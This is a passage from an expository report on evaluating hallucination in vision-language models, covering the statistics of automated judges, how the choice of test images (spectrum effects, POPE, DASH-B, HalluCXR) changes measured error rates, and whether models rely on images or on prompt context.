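A correction also requires automated verdicts that carry some information about which outputs are defective. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated judge scored each test conversation, and a separate gate gave the pass-or-fail verdict that could block a release. In one batch, people who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. The gate's catch rate pooled over all batches was about 18%.

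When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative at any specificity, so the corrected rate cannot be positive. A small nonzero rate isn't much more useful unless the evaluator knows the specificity. If a gate with a sensitivity of 20% flags 10% of conversations, the corrected rate is 50% at a specificity of 100%, 33% at 95%, and zero at 90%. Zhang and colleagues had not measured the specificity, and they calculated sensitivity over recurring problems rather than individual conversations, so they treat their estimate of a three- to sixfold undercount as illustrative.

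The low catch rate mostly reflects how the developers set up the system. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. In 114 of these notes, it described a fault in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, but its scoring form had no category for such faults, and it recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. "One in five" is therefore the sensitivity of the whole pipeline and is weak evidence of what the language model could detect. A correction still needs the pipeline's sensitivity, because the pipeline produces the apparent rate.

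### Does a judge's accuracy carry over to another model?

Evaluators can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse the values for other models only if the values are the same on every model's outputs. Reuse is appealing because labeling a new calibration set for every model is expensive.

A judge's accuracy probably varies with the models it is judging. Valjakka and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged far fewer correct answers after the researchers removed extra detail, so such a judge would have a higher specificity on a model that gives short answers than on one that adds detail. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's J was 0.43 for Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4 against Qwen3-235B, though each estimate comes from fewer than 50 votes.

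If a judge's accuracy differs even slightly between two models, applying the same correction to both widens any spurious gap this creates between their rates. For example, the earlier judge, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, might have the same sensitivity but only 75% specificity on a second model. If both models have a true rate of 20%, the judge flags 34% of the first model's outputs and 38% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first model's calibration set gives 20% and 26%, which widens the spurious gap from four points to nearly six. With a J of 0.10, the correction would widen the same four-point gap to 40 points.

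Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrated this with questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate, but the estimates were as follows:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
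|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the raw judge's error, and its interval clearly excluded the true difference. Separate calibration avoided this false precision, but its interval was too wide to use. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, though its interval narrowly excluded the true value. The results followed the same pattern with the other judge, Gemma 4 31B.

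Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing one correction between models, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Checking J for each model also requires human labels for each model, so sharing a correction avoids much less labeling.

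A judge's accuracy can also change with the subject matter. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, took formulas that convert a judge's score into a probability, fitted them in one domain and applied them in another. They did this 1,176 times, with 13 judges and eight domains. The change in the judge's accuracy between domains correlated only weakly with the formulas' failures. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

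*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes correcting a rate only where the calibration set covers the outputs under evaluation and the judge is informative. Otherwise, evaluators would report a range of possible values and have people audit a random sample. The proposal has not yet been tested on real evaluations with live judges. *HalluCXR* couldn't have met the proposal's conditions, because its judge's validation included only 38 clean outputs from five models, an average of about eight per model.

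### Latent class analysis

When no trusted reference is available, latent class analysis treats the true status of each case as unknown and infers it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences.

Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares must sum to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six, which matches the number of unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. With three tests, one population is enough, because it supplies seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. In both designs, researchers must also assume that the tests are better than chance. Otherwise, swapping the labels "faulty" and "sound" would fit the data equally well.

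The two-population design assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, the assumption that failed in the MMLU-Pro study. Both designs also assume conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true status, an error by one test does not make an error by another more likely.

Suppose several judges read 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. Another 100 are sound but contain a true, unusual detail that looks invented. Each judge independently flags 90% of the faulty outputs, 90% of the unusual ones and 5% of the other 700. The analysis can't distinguish the faulty outputs from the unusual ones, because the judges treat them identically. It therefore reports the share of outputs that look faulty, 30%, instead of the share that are faulty, 20%, and a specificity of 95% instead of 84%. Adding judges with the same weakness would not correct these estimates,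 and the statistical model would still fit the data perfectly.

Language models are likely to share such weaknesses because developers train them on similar text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking whether a source supports a claim. Because the models shared errors, their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

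Choosing judges from different developers does not reliably prevent correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were more strongly correlated within model families on one benchmark but not on another. Very similar training does appear to increase the correlation, which was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

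Two judges can also agree often because both flag nearly everything. Wang and Li had GPT-5.1 check the work of their Gemini judge, and the two agreed on 97.4% of 2,158 outputs. Their kappa of 0.515 implies that they would have agreed on about 95% by chance.

Repeated runs of one judge aren't independent tests either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adapts latent class analysis to repeated verdicts from a single model and allows for correlation between them. Like the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the method works poorly when J is small. Repetition can reveal where a model's verdicts are inconsistent, but it can't distinguish an error made on every run from a correct verdict.

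### Ranking models without a reference

Ranking models requires less information than estimating their rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that a single judge can rank models correctly on yes-or-no scores, without any human labels, if it is better than chance and equally accurate on every model. This follows from $a = J\theta + (1-\text{specificity})$. When J is positive and both J and the specificity are the same for every model, a higher true rate gives a higher apparent rate, so the biased apparent rates still rank the models correctly. If the judges are also among the models being ranked and may favor their own answers, two judges and four models are enough.

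With three or more score levels, the guarantee disappears. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models as 1 (unsupported), 2 (partly supported) or 3 (supported). The numbers of answers at each level are:

| | Judge's scores (1 / 2 / 3) | Average | True scores if the judge marks a fifth of true 2s as 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 30 / 40 / 30 | 2.00 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 2.10 |
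| **Model B** | 40 / 16 / 44 | 2.04 | 36 / 20 / 44 | 2.08 |

Model B is better if the judge is perfect, but Model A is better if the judge is slightly too strict with partly supported answers. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so a larger test set can't show which model is better.

How much this matters depends on how close the models are. Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that lets the judges' accuracy vary between the models under test, and applied it to five benchmarks. Allowing large variations hardly changed the rankings on three of them. On MMLU-Pro and the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, where they ranked 19 models, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86. On Omni-MATH, conventional 95% intervals, which treat the judges as reliable, contained a model's true rank only 37% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty about the judges raised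 this to 74%.

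## How does the choice of test images change the result?

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, an error rate describes a model only on images like those in the test. A model may rarely invent objects in photographs of tidy rooms but often do so in cluttered ones. Medical researchers have studied the same problem, which they call the spectrum effect, since the 1970s. A diagnostic test's measured accuracy varies with the mix of people who take it.

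### The spectrum effect in medicine

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). Researchers came to call this spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because accuracy really does differ between groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. It becomes biased when someone applies it to a different one.

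The effect arises because many diseases have no sharp boundary. A person has diabetes if their fasting blood sugar is at least 7.0 mmol/L, and a slightly inaccurate measurement is most likely to misclassify people close to that line. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick people are just above the line, and specificity on how many of the healthy people are just below it. Other conditions can also resemble the disease. Kidney failure can raise the level of a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart failure. If a model has to say whether a photograph contains a dog, a photograph that shows only a tail sticking out from behind a sofa is a borderline positive, and a photograph of a toy dog is a negative that is easily mistaken for a positive.

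Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor who reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have such an infection.

| People in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic | 97% | 97% | 78% |
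| A cross-section of the general population | 72% | 92% | 50% |

In the first study, about 96% of the positive results were correct. Adjusting for the lower prevalence among the doctor's patients lowers this to 78%, but the true figure is closer to 50% because those patients are also harder to classify than the people in the study.

The first study has a case-control design, meaning that researchers recruited sick and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select people who are more clearly sick or healthy than those tested in practice. This selection inflates the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN). Across 218 test evaluations in published medical studies, those that compared a diseased group with a separate control group overestimated this ratio threefold on average (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

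Accuracy also differs between groups of real patients. A positive exercise test for coronary artery disease multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. Some researchers have concluded that a test's accuracy is "unpredictable", according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. Others have proposed reporting the probability of disease after each result instead, but that probability is no more stable, since it depends on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

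### Prevalence and difficulty

A change in prevalence alone alters precision but not sensitivity or specificity, as in the earlier example of three hospitals. A change in difficulty alters sensitivity or specificity even if prevalence stays the same. The two changes usually occur together. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population with less disease by lowering everyone's underlying values, which left the people who still had the disease closer to the threshold. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% over the range of prevalences they tried.

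POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, separates difficulty from prevalence almost completely. Its three versions all have a prevalence of 50% and differ only in the absent objects used in the questions. The table uses the counts Neuhaus and Hein published in 2025 for POPE's original labels.

| Model | Sensitivity | False positives, random set | Popular set | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
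| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 7.1% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 91.2% | 5.9% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO fabricates almost five times as often on the adversarial set as on the random one. Prevalence is the same in both sets, but the model's precision falls from 93.1% to 74.0% and its Youden's J from 0.89 to 0.62. By F1, it ranks third of 17 models on the random set, twelfth on the popular set and last on the adversarial set. Ovis2-8B rises from ninth on the random set to first on the adversarial set.

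Label errors can't explain the rise in fabricated objects from the random set to the adversarial set. Even if InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had answered "yes" to every adversarial question whose "no" label was wrong or ambiguous, it would still have fabricated an object in about 27% of the cases where the object was confirmed absent, compared with at most 7.2% in the random set.

Researchers often report the average of the three sets, which for this model is a false positive rate of 20.7%. That average describes a user whose questions about absent objects resemble each of the three sets equally often. If 80% of a user's questions resembled the random set, 15% the popular set and 5% the adversarial set, the rate would be 10.6%. No common factor converts one set's results into another's, because the gap between the random and adversarial sets is 27 points for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and less than four for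 PaliGemma2-3B.

### Images chosen because models failed on them

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) made the negatives harder still. They built an automated search for real images in which a model reports an object that isn't there, and ran it on PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models for 380 kinds of object. The search found more than 950,000 such images in 19,000 groups of similar pictures. Their benchmark, DASH-B, has 1,341 images from the search and 1,341 that do contain the object.

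| Model | False positives, POPE adversarial | False positives, DASH-B | Sensitivity, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 33.7% | 45.2% | 97.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 21.9% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | 8.8% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 4.3% | 59.1% | 96.8% |

Of the four models, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO fabricates the most on POPE's adversarial set and the least on DASH-B. The two benchmarks test different weaknesses. POPE's adversarial questions test whether a model infers one object from another, such as a keyboard from a laptop, while DASH-B tests whether it mistakes what is in the image for something else. This comparison is less controlled than the one within POPE because DASH-B also uses different objects and positive images and a slightly different question. PaliGemma2-3B's sensitivity is 17 points higher on DASH-B than on POPE, partly because many of POPE's "yes"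 labels are wrong.

The search also disadvantages the models that guided it. PaliGemma-3B had one of the lowest false positive rates on POPE's adversarial set, 5.2%, but its rate on DASH-B was 73.6%, the second highest of 18 models. Part of this increase is probably because DASH-B includes images that the researchers found through PaliGemma-3B's mistakes. Those images raise another model's false positive rate only if it makes the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the search, had the lowest false positive rate on DASH-B, 23.0%. Its lead over the three models that were used is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on other images.

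### Normal and abnormal X-rays in HalluCXR

Test sets also differ in how many images contain findings. In *HalluCXR*, 18% of the X-rays are normal, with no labeled findings. Wang and Li published the share of outputs with a fabrication or an omission for each stratum. The last column applies these rates to a hypothetical clinic where 70% of X-rays are normal and the abnormal ones have the same mix as in the study.

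| Model | Normal | One finding | Two or three | Four or more | Published rate | With 70% normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 81.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% | 61.9% | 27.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 78.8% | 76.2% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 85.1% | 76.8% | 72.7% | 76.6% | 72.9% |
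| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 57.6% |

Qwen2-VL averages 90.8% over the three abnormal strata, so its new rate is 0.7 × 43.4% + 0.3 × 90.8% = 57.6%. Although the models' answers are unchanged, Qwen2-VL moves from last place to second, and Gemini 3 Flash moves from fourth to last. The two would tie if 34% of the X-rays were normal.

The order reverses because a normal image has no labeled finding to omit, so adding normal images favors models that report too little over models that report too much. When asked about particular findings, Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no", with a specificity of 88.8% and a sensitivity of 20.8%. Gemini tended to answer "yes", and its published scores imply a specificity of about 7%. The earlier model that always writes "This is a chest X-ray" would benefit most, as its error rate on open descriptions would fall from 82% to 30%.

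Changing the images also changes the questions. Wang and Li based each yes-or-no question on a finding that the X-ray's labels marked as present or absent, so the right answer for a normal X-ray is always "no". The right answer was "yes" for 79% of questions across the benchmark, but would be "yes" for only about 29% at the hypothetical clinic. A tendency to answer "yes" would therefore help a model on the benchmark but seriously hurt its accuracy at the clinic.

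Conclusions about severe errors also depend on the mix of images. Wang and Li use the term "normal-image paradox" for their finding that 51.9% of the hallucinations on normal X-rays received the highest severity grade, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% in the other strata. These figures are shares of the errors in each stratum. When severe errors are instead measured as the share of outputs containing one, only Gemini had its highest rate on normal X-rays. Qwen2-VL's rate was 55% on normal X-rays and at least 83% on the others. At the clinic with 70% normal X-rays, Qwen2-VL's severe error rate would fall from 80.2% to about 64% and Gemini's would rise from 43.0% to about 58%, shrinking Gemini's lead from 37 percentage points to about six. The severity grades come mostly from the automated judge, so they are rougher than the keyword counts.

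### The same models at different hospitals

The hypothetical clinic changes only the share of normal X-rays, but real hospitals differ in many ways. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on six findings, using images from three sources. MIMIC-CXR comes from a US academic hospital with many intensive-care patients, OpenI mostly from US outpatients, and PadChest from a Spanish regional hospital. Among the findings that the researchers could score, prevalence ranged from 19% to 97% in MIMIC-CXR and was below 10% in the other two.

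CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, missed between 8% and 44% of the positive cases in MIMIC-CXR, depending on the finding. In PadChest, it missed every positive case for five of the six findings and 89% of the cases for the sixth, enlarged heart. Its false positive rates were higher in MIMIC-CXR than in OpenI for all six findings, by 17.5 percentage points for pleural effusion and 55.6 for atelectasis. These differences fit the pattern in the simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, where sensitivity was lower and specificity higher when disease was rarer.

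But the spectrum effect is only one possible explanation, because the sources also label their images differently. In MIMIC-CXR, Yu and colleagues could score a finding only if the report clearly stated that it was present or absent, so they could score only about a fifth of MedGemma's answers there. For atelectasis, only 18 negative cases remained, and these could be unusually hard because radiologists choose which absences to record. In OpenI and PadChest, every finding had a definite label. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the patients from the effect of the labeling.

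The effect of moving to another hospital depended on the model. CheXagent and MedGemma were tested on the same images with the same labels. Of the 17 statistically significant differences in false positive rate between sources found in at least one model, only six appeared in both. A hospital therefore can't use the change in one model's error rate to predict the change in another's.

Accuracy would have hidden the worst failure. When asked for a written report, LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, produced no findings in any of its 60,070 scored answers. Its accuracy on each finding therefore equalled the share of images without that finding, which is above 90% for every finding in PadChest. When the researchers asked about each finding separately, the model marked every one as present, which would have put its accuracy below 10%.

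### The case for hard and enriched image sets

Deliberately difficult images reduce the number of images needed to find failures. If a model fabricates an object in 1% of ordinary photographs, finding 100 fabrications takes about 10,000 photographs. At InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's rate on DASH-B, it takes about 220. Developers can use these failures to improve a model. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma-3B further on the images their search had found for it, which reduced its object hallucinations. Hard images also show differences between models that all do well on easy ones. The false positive rates of the 17 models differ by up to 6.5 percentage points on POPE's random set and up to 29.5 on its adversarial set.

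Enriched sets include more positive cases than would occur naturally, so sensitivity can be estimated from fewer images. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points requires about 60 positive cases. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital would need about 6,000 consecutive X-rays to collect that many. Even *HalluCXR*, which includes far more disease than most clinics see, has only 21 cases of collapsed lung.

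Paired questions can also expose failures. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark of 57,132 questions about 6,303 medical images. It pairs each question about something in the image with one about something that isn't there. For a brain scan with a lesion in the right temporal lobe, a model might have to answer "yes" when asked about a lesion in that lobe and "no" when asked about one in the right thalamus. The model gets credit only if both answers are right, so one that always answers "yes" scores zero.

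| Model | Average accuracy per question | Both answers right | Same answer to both questions | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 55.6% | 41% | 3% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.8% | 19.3% | 73% | 8% |

The last two columns follow approximately from the first two. A model that gives the same answer to both questions gets exactly one of them right, so its average accuracy is the share of pairs with two right answers plus half the share with one. LLaVA-v1 gave the same answer to both questions in nearly three quarters of the pairs, which you couldn't tell from an accuracy of 55.8%.

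GPT-4o's score falls from 76.3% to 55.6% on the same questions when the scoring rule requires both answers in a pair to be correct. A model that answered each question correctly 76.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get both right in 58% of the pairs, so the stricter rule would produce most of this fall even if the adversarial questions were no harder. Yan and colleagues present the fall as evidence of GPT-4o's vulnerability to adversarial questions, but it doesn't measure how much harder those questions are.

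"Adversarial" also describes different levels of difficulty in different benchmarks. ProbMed uses a random false finding or location, POPE's adversarial set uses an object likely to appear alongside what is in the picture, and DASH-B uses images that have already fooled a model. ProbMed's images may even be easier than usual. Yan and colleagues took most of them from a collection of captioned figures and kept those with "clear indications of normal or abnormal conditions", which leaves out the borderline cases where diagnostic tests make most of their mistakes.

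### The case for consecutive sampling

None of these sets shows how often a model fabricates in use. Estimating that requires images that represent the ones users will submit. The usual method in medicine is to include every eligible patient in order of arrival, or a random sample of them. A consecutive sample of users' images would include blurred, borderline and tedious ones in their natural proportions, and the evaluator couldn't leave out awkward cases without stating a reason. It would also show how common each finding is, so precision measured on the sample would apply to actual use. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that sampling cases and controls separately can't provide this. POPE's precision figures, for example, apply only where half of the objects asked about are present.

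A consecutive sample must be large to include enough rare findings. At a prevalence of 1%, a consecutive sample of 856 X-rays would contain about nine collapsed lungs, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The sample also represents only the place and period it came from. A year of photographs submitted to an app for blind users would be of little use for predicting a model's errors on satellite images.

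A hospital can get most of the benefits of both designs by sampling at known rates. Suppose the written reports for 10,000 consecutive X-rays mention a collapsed lung in 100 cases, and assume for simplicity that the reports are right. Evaluators test the model on all 100 and on a random 500 of the other 9,900. The model detects 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs and falsely reports a collapsed lung in 10 of the 500 other X-rays, a false positive rate of 2%.

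| | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sampled | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Weighted to all 10,000 X-rays | 80 | 198 | 29% |

Each of the 500 X-rays represents 19.8 in the hospital, so the ten fabrications represent 198. By testing 600 X-rays instead of 10,000, the evaluators can still estimate sensitivity, specificity and precision for the whole hospital, though precision calculated without the weights would have been badly misleading.

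For either design, evaluators first have to define the intended use, including who will submit the images, what they will ask and which images are out of scope. DASH-B suits a developer looking for weaknesses, while a hospital choosing a model to screen outpatients needs outpatient X-rays. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend testing on data from the population in which doctors will use the test, and reporting accuracy by subgroup so that others can judge how much it varies. If there are many subgroups, evaluators can use statistical models to estimate how several characteristics affect sensitivity and specificity at once.

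### Reweighting and its limits

If a study publishes its results by stratum, readers can adapt them to their own mix of cases, as the *HalluCXR* table does. Let $e_k$ be the error rate in stratum $k$ and $\pi_k$ the share of that stratum in the intended use. The expected rate is

$$\sum_k \pi_k \, e_k$$

The strata should contain only positive cases when calculating sensitivity and only negative cases when calculating specificity. This calculation is impossible if a study publishes only an overall rate.

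Reweighting adds uncertainty when it relies heavily on a small stratum. In the example with 70% normal X-rays, most of the weight falls on 18% of the data. Even if the outputs were independent, the margin of error for Qwen2-VL would roughly double, from 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points. That is still much smaller than the 25-point gap between Qwen2-VL and Gemini, but Qwen2-VL's lead of less than three points over GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance.

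The calculation also assumes that images in a stratum are equally difficult wherever they come from. The normal X-rays in *HalluCXR* come from one hospital, and some of the patients may have had tubes, wires or earlier surgery that a healthy outpatient would not. If these features prompt fabrications, 89.1% is too high for Gemini on outpatients. Finer strata could separate patients with and without tubes, but each added characteristic leaves fewer images per group. Reweighting also can't supply an error rate for types of image the study left out, such as side views, because *HalluCXR* has only frontal X-rays. Label errors remain within each stratum, and reweighting toward normal X-rays gives more weight to any findings that the radiologists left out of their reports.

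Results on images selected for their difficulty are harder to convert into an overall rate, because the share of such images in ordinary use is unknown. Suppose a model fabricates an object in 45% of images like those in DASH-B and 2% of all others. Its overall rate would be 2.4% if the difficult images made up 1% of those in use, and 6.3% if they made up 10%. DASH-B provides neither their share nor the model's rate on other images, so a developer would need a random sample of ordinary images to estimate both.

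A modest number of local labels may be more useful than a complex adjustment. Yu and colleagues simulated hospitals that wanted to know how often a model's answers would agree with their own labels. Each hospital had results from two others and up to 200 labeled findings of its own. In the hardest case, MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR with 200 local labels, a single average over all the data had a mean error of 37 percentage points. A method that started from that shared information and then updated the estimate for each finding with local counts had a mean error of eight points.

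Relying on local counts helped mostly in MIMIC-CXR, whose patients differed most from those at the other sources, and helped little or not at all at the other two. The method's 95% intervals were also too narrow, covering the later results only 87% of the time overall and 78% in MIMIC-CXR. So 200 labels spread over six findings weren't enough for reliable intervals there.

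## Is the model using the image, or the prompt and background information?

A radiologist usually reads an X-ray alongside a note about the patient's age, symptoms and history. The note can affect the reading, so researchers who follow the STARD checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues report whether clinical information was available to whoever performed or read the index test. For a vision-language model, the equivalent is everything in the prompt besides the image, including the wording of the question and any answer options.

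*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* notes that test readers need this information to interpret some tests correctly in practice, although it can also produce high but biased agreement with the reference standard. In *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read tests both ways. Clinical information generally improved accuracy and never significantly reduced it. Loy and Irwig recommended that future studies also estimate how accurate the clinical information is by itself, which evaluations of AI models often fail to do.

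### Right answers that don't come from the image

Suppose 100 patients have a fever, and 60 of them have pneumonia visible on an X-ray. Another 100 have no fever, and 10 of them have pneumonia. A model ignores the X-rays and reports pneumonia whenever the prompt mentions a fever. It gets 60 true positives, 40 false positives, 10 false negatives and 90 true negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 69% and a Youden's J of 0.55.

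The model reports pneumonia in every patient with a fever and in no patient without one, so its J is zero within each group. It can't distinguish between two patients with the same prompt, although the figures for all patients together suggest that it reads X-rays moderately well.

The 60 correct reports match their X-rays, so a study that checks claims against images would count them as supported. But the model inferred these claims from the prompt and would have written the same reports whatever the X-rays showed, so the claims are not grounded in the images. Such a model fails when the image contradicts what the prompt suggests. Here it misses all ten cases of pneumonia without a fever, which are the cases where a doctor would most need the X-ray.

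### Seven models with and without clinical context

Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, gave seven models 180 images, divided equally among X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model read every image with and without clinical context, producing 2,520 assessments. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the researchers used between December 2024 and March 2025. Two radiologists checked each response for findings that were absent from the image, and 74.4% of the responses contained at least one.

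| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis** | 134 of 1,260 (10.6%) | 302 of 1,260 (24.0%) |
| **Fabricated finding** | 1,026 of 1,260 (81.4%) | 849 of 1,260 (67.4%) |

Von der Stück and colleagues report that hallucinations fell from 83.5% to 67.4% with context. Their counts give 81.4% instead of 83.5%, so the fall was 14 percentage points instead of 16.

This fall doesn't show that the models read the images better, because the two prompts differed in several ways. The prompt without context asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The one with context gave the type of image and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and also asked which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis. That question could have increased fabrications by leading models to name a finding, or reduced them by focusing models on a single finding.

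The context may also have helped the models guess the diagnosis. A model that guesses correctly and then lists the usual signs of that disease will often be right about the image. The counts fit this explanation, since the models made 168 more correct diagnoses with context and gave 177 fewer responses with a fabrication. The two changes were similar in size within each model, from 9 and 13 for LLaVA to 35 and 42 for ChatGPT-4o. But the totals don't show whether the cases that gained a correct diagnosis were the same ones that lost a fabrication. Context could also have directed the models to the right part of the image, as it might for a radiologist.

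Giving the models the context without the images would have helped separate these explanations. If accuracy had stayed near 24%, the images would have contributed little. If it had fallen to 5%, most of the correct diagnoses would have depended on the images as well as the context.

The models' explanations can't replace this control. The models often cited symptoms or demographics as the reason for a diagnosis, but the reason a model gives may not be the one that led to its answer. They could also report plausible findings that weren't real. The radiologists judged that Gemini 2.0's findings fitted its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, yet 78 of its 180 responses with context contained a hallucination.

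### Describing images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any, and called a confident description of a nonexistent picture a "mirage". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

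Another study found a much lower rate. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes work by Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images that he had not attached. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses and declined to answer in the rest. The invented diagnoses depended on the patient described in the prompt. For example, Claude named melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole.

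The two rates measure different things. Vohra counted invented diagnoses, while Asadi and colleagues also asked about birds, paintings and license plates. They used GPT-5 as an automated judge and counted every response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Both rates depend on the questions asked, so neither is a general property of the models.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how much the text reveals about the answers, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would be right about half the time. A model that scored 70% with images could keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

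MedXpertQA-MM is a medical benchmark with five answer options, so guessing at random scores 20% on average. The last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting 20 points from both accuracies before dividing.

| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
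| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues state that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this, since adding images raised its accuracy by 39.9 points.

Even after correction, the share measures how well the model can do with the text alone, not how often it ignores an image it has been given. A model might use the image and reach an answer that the text would also have suggested. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

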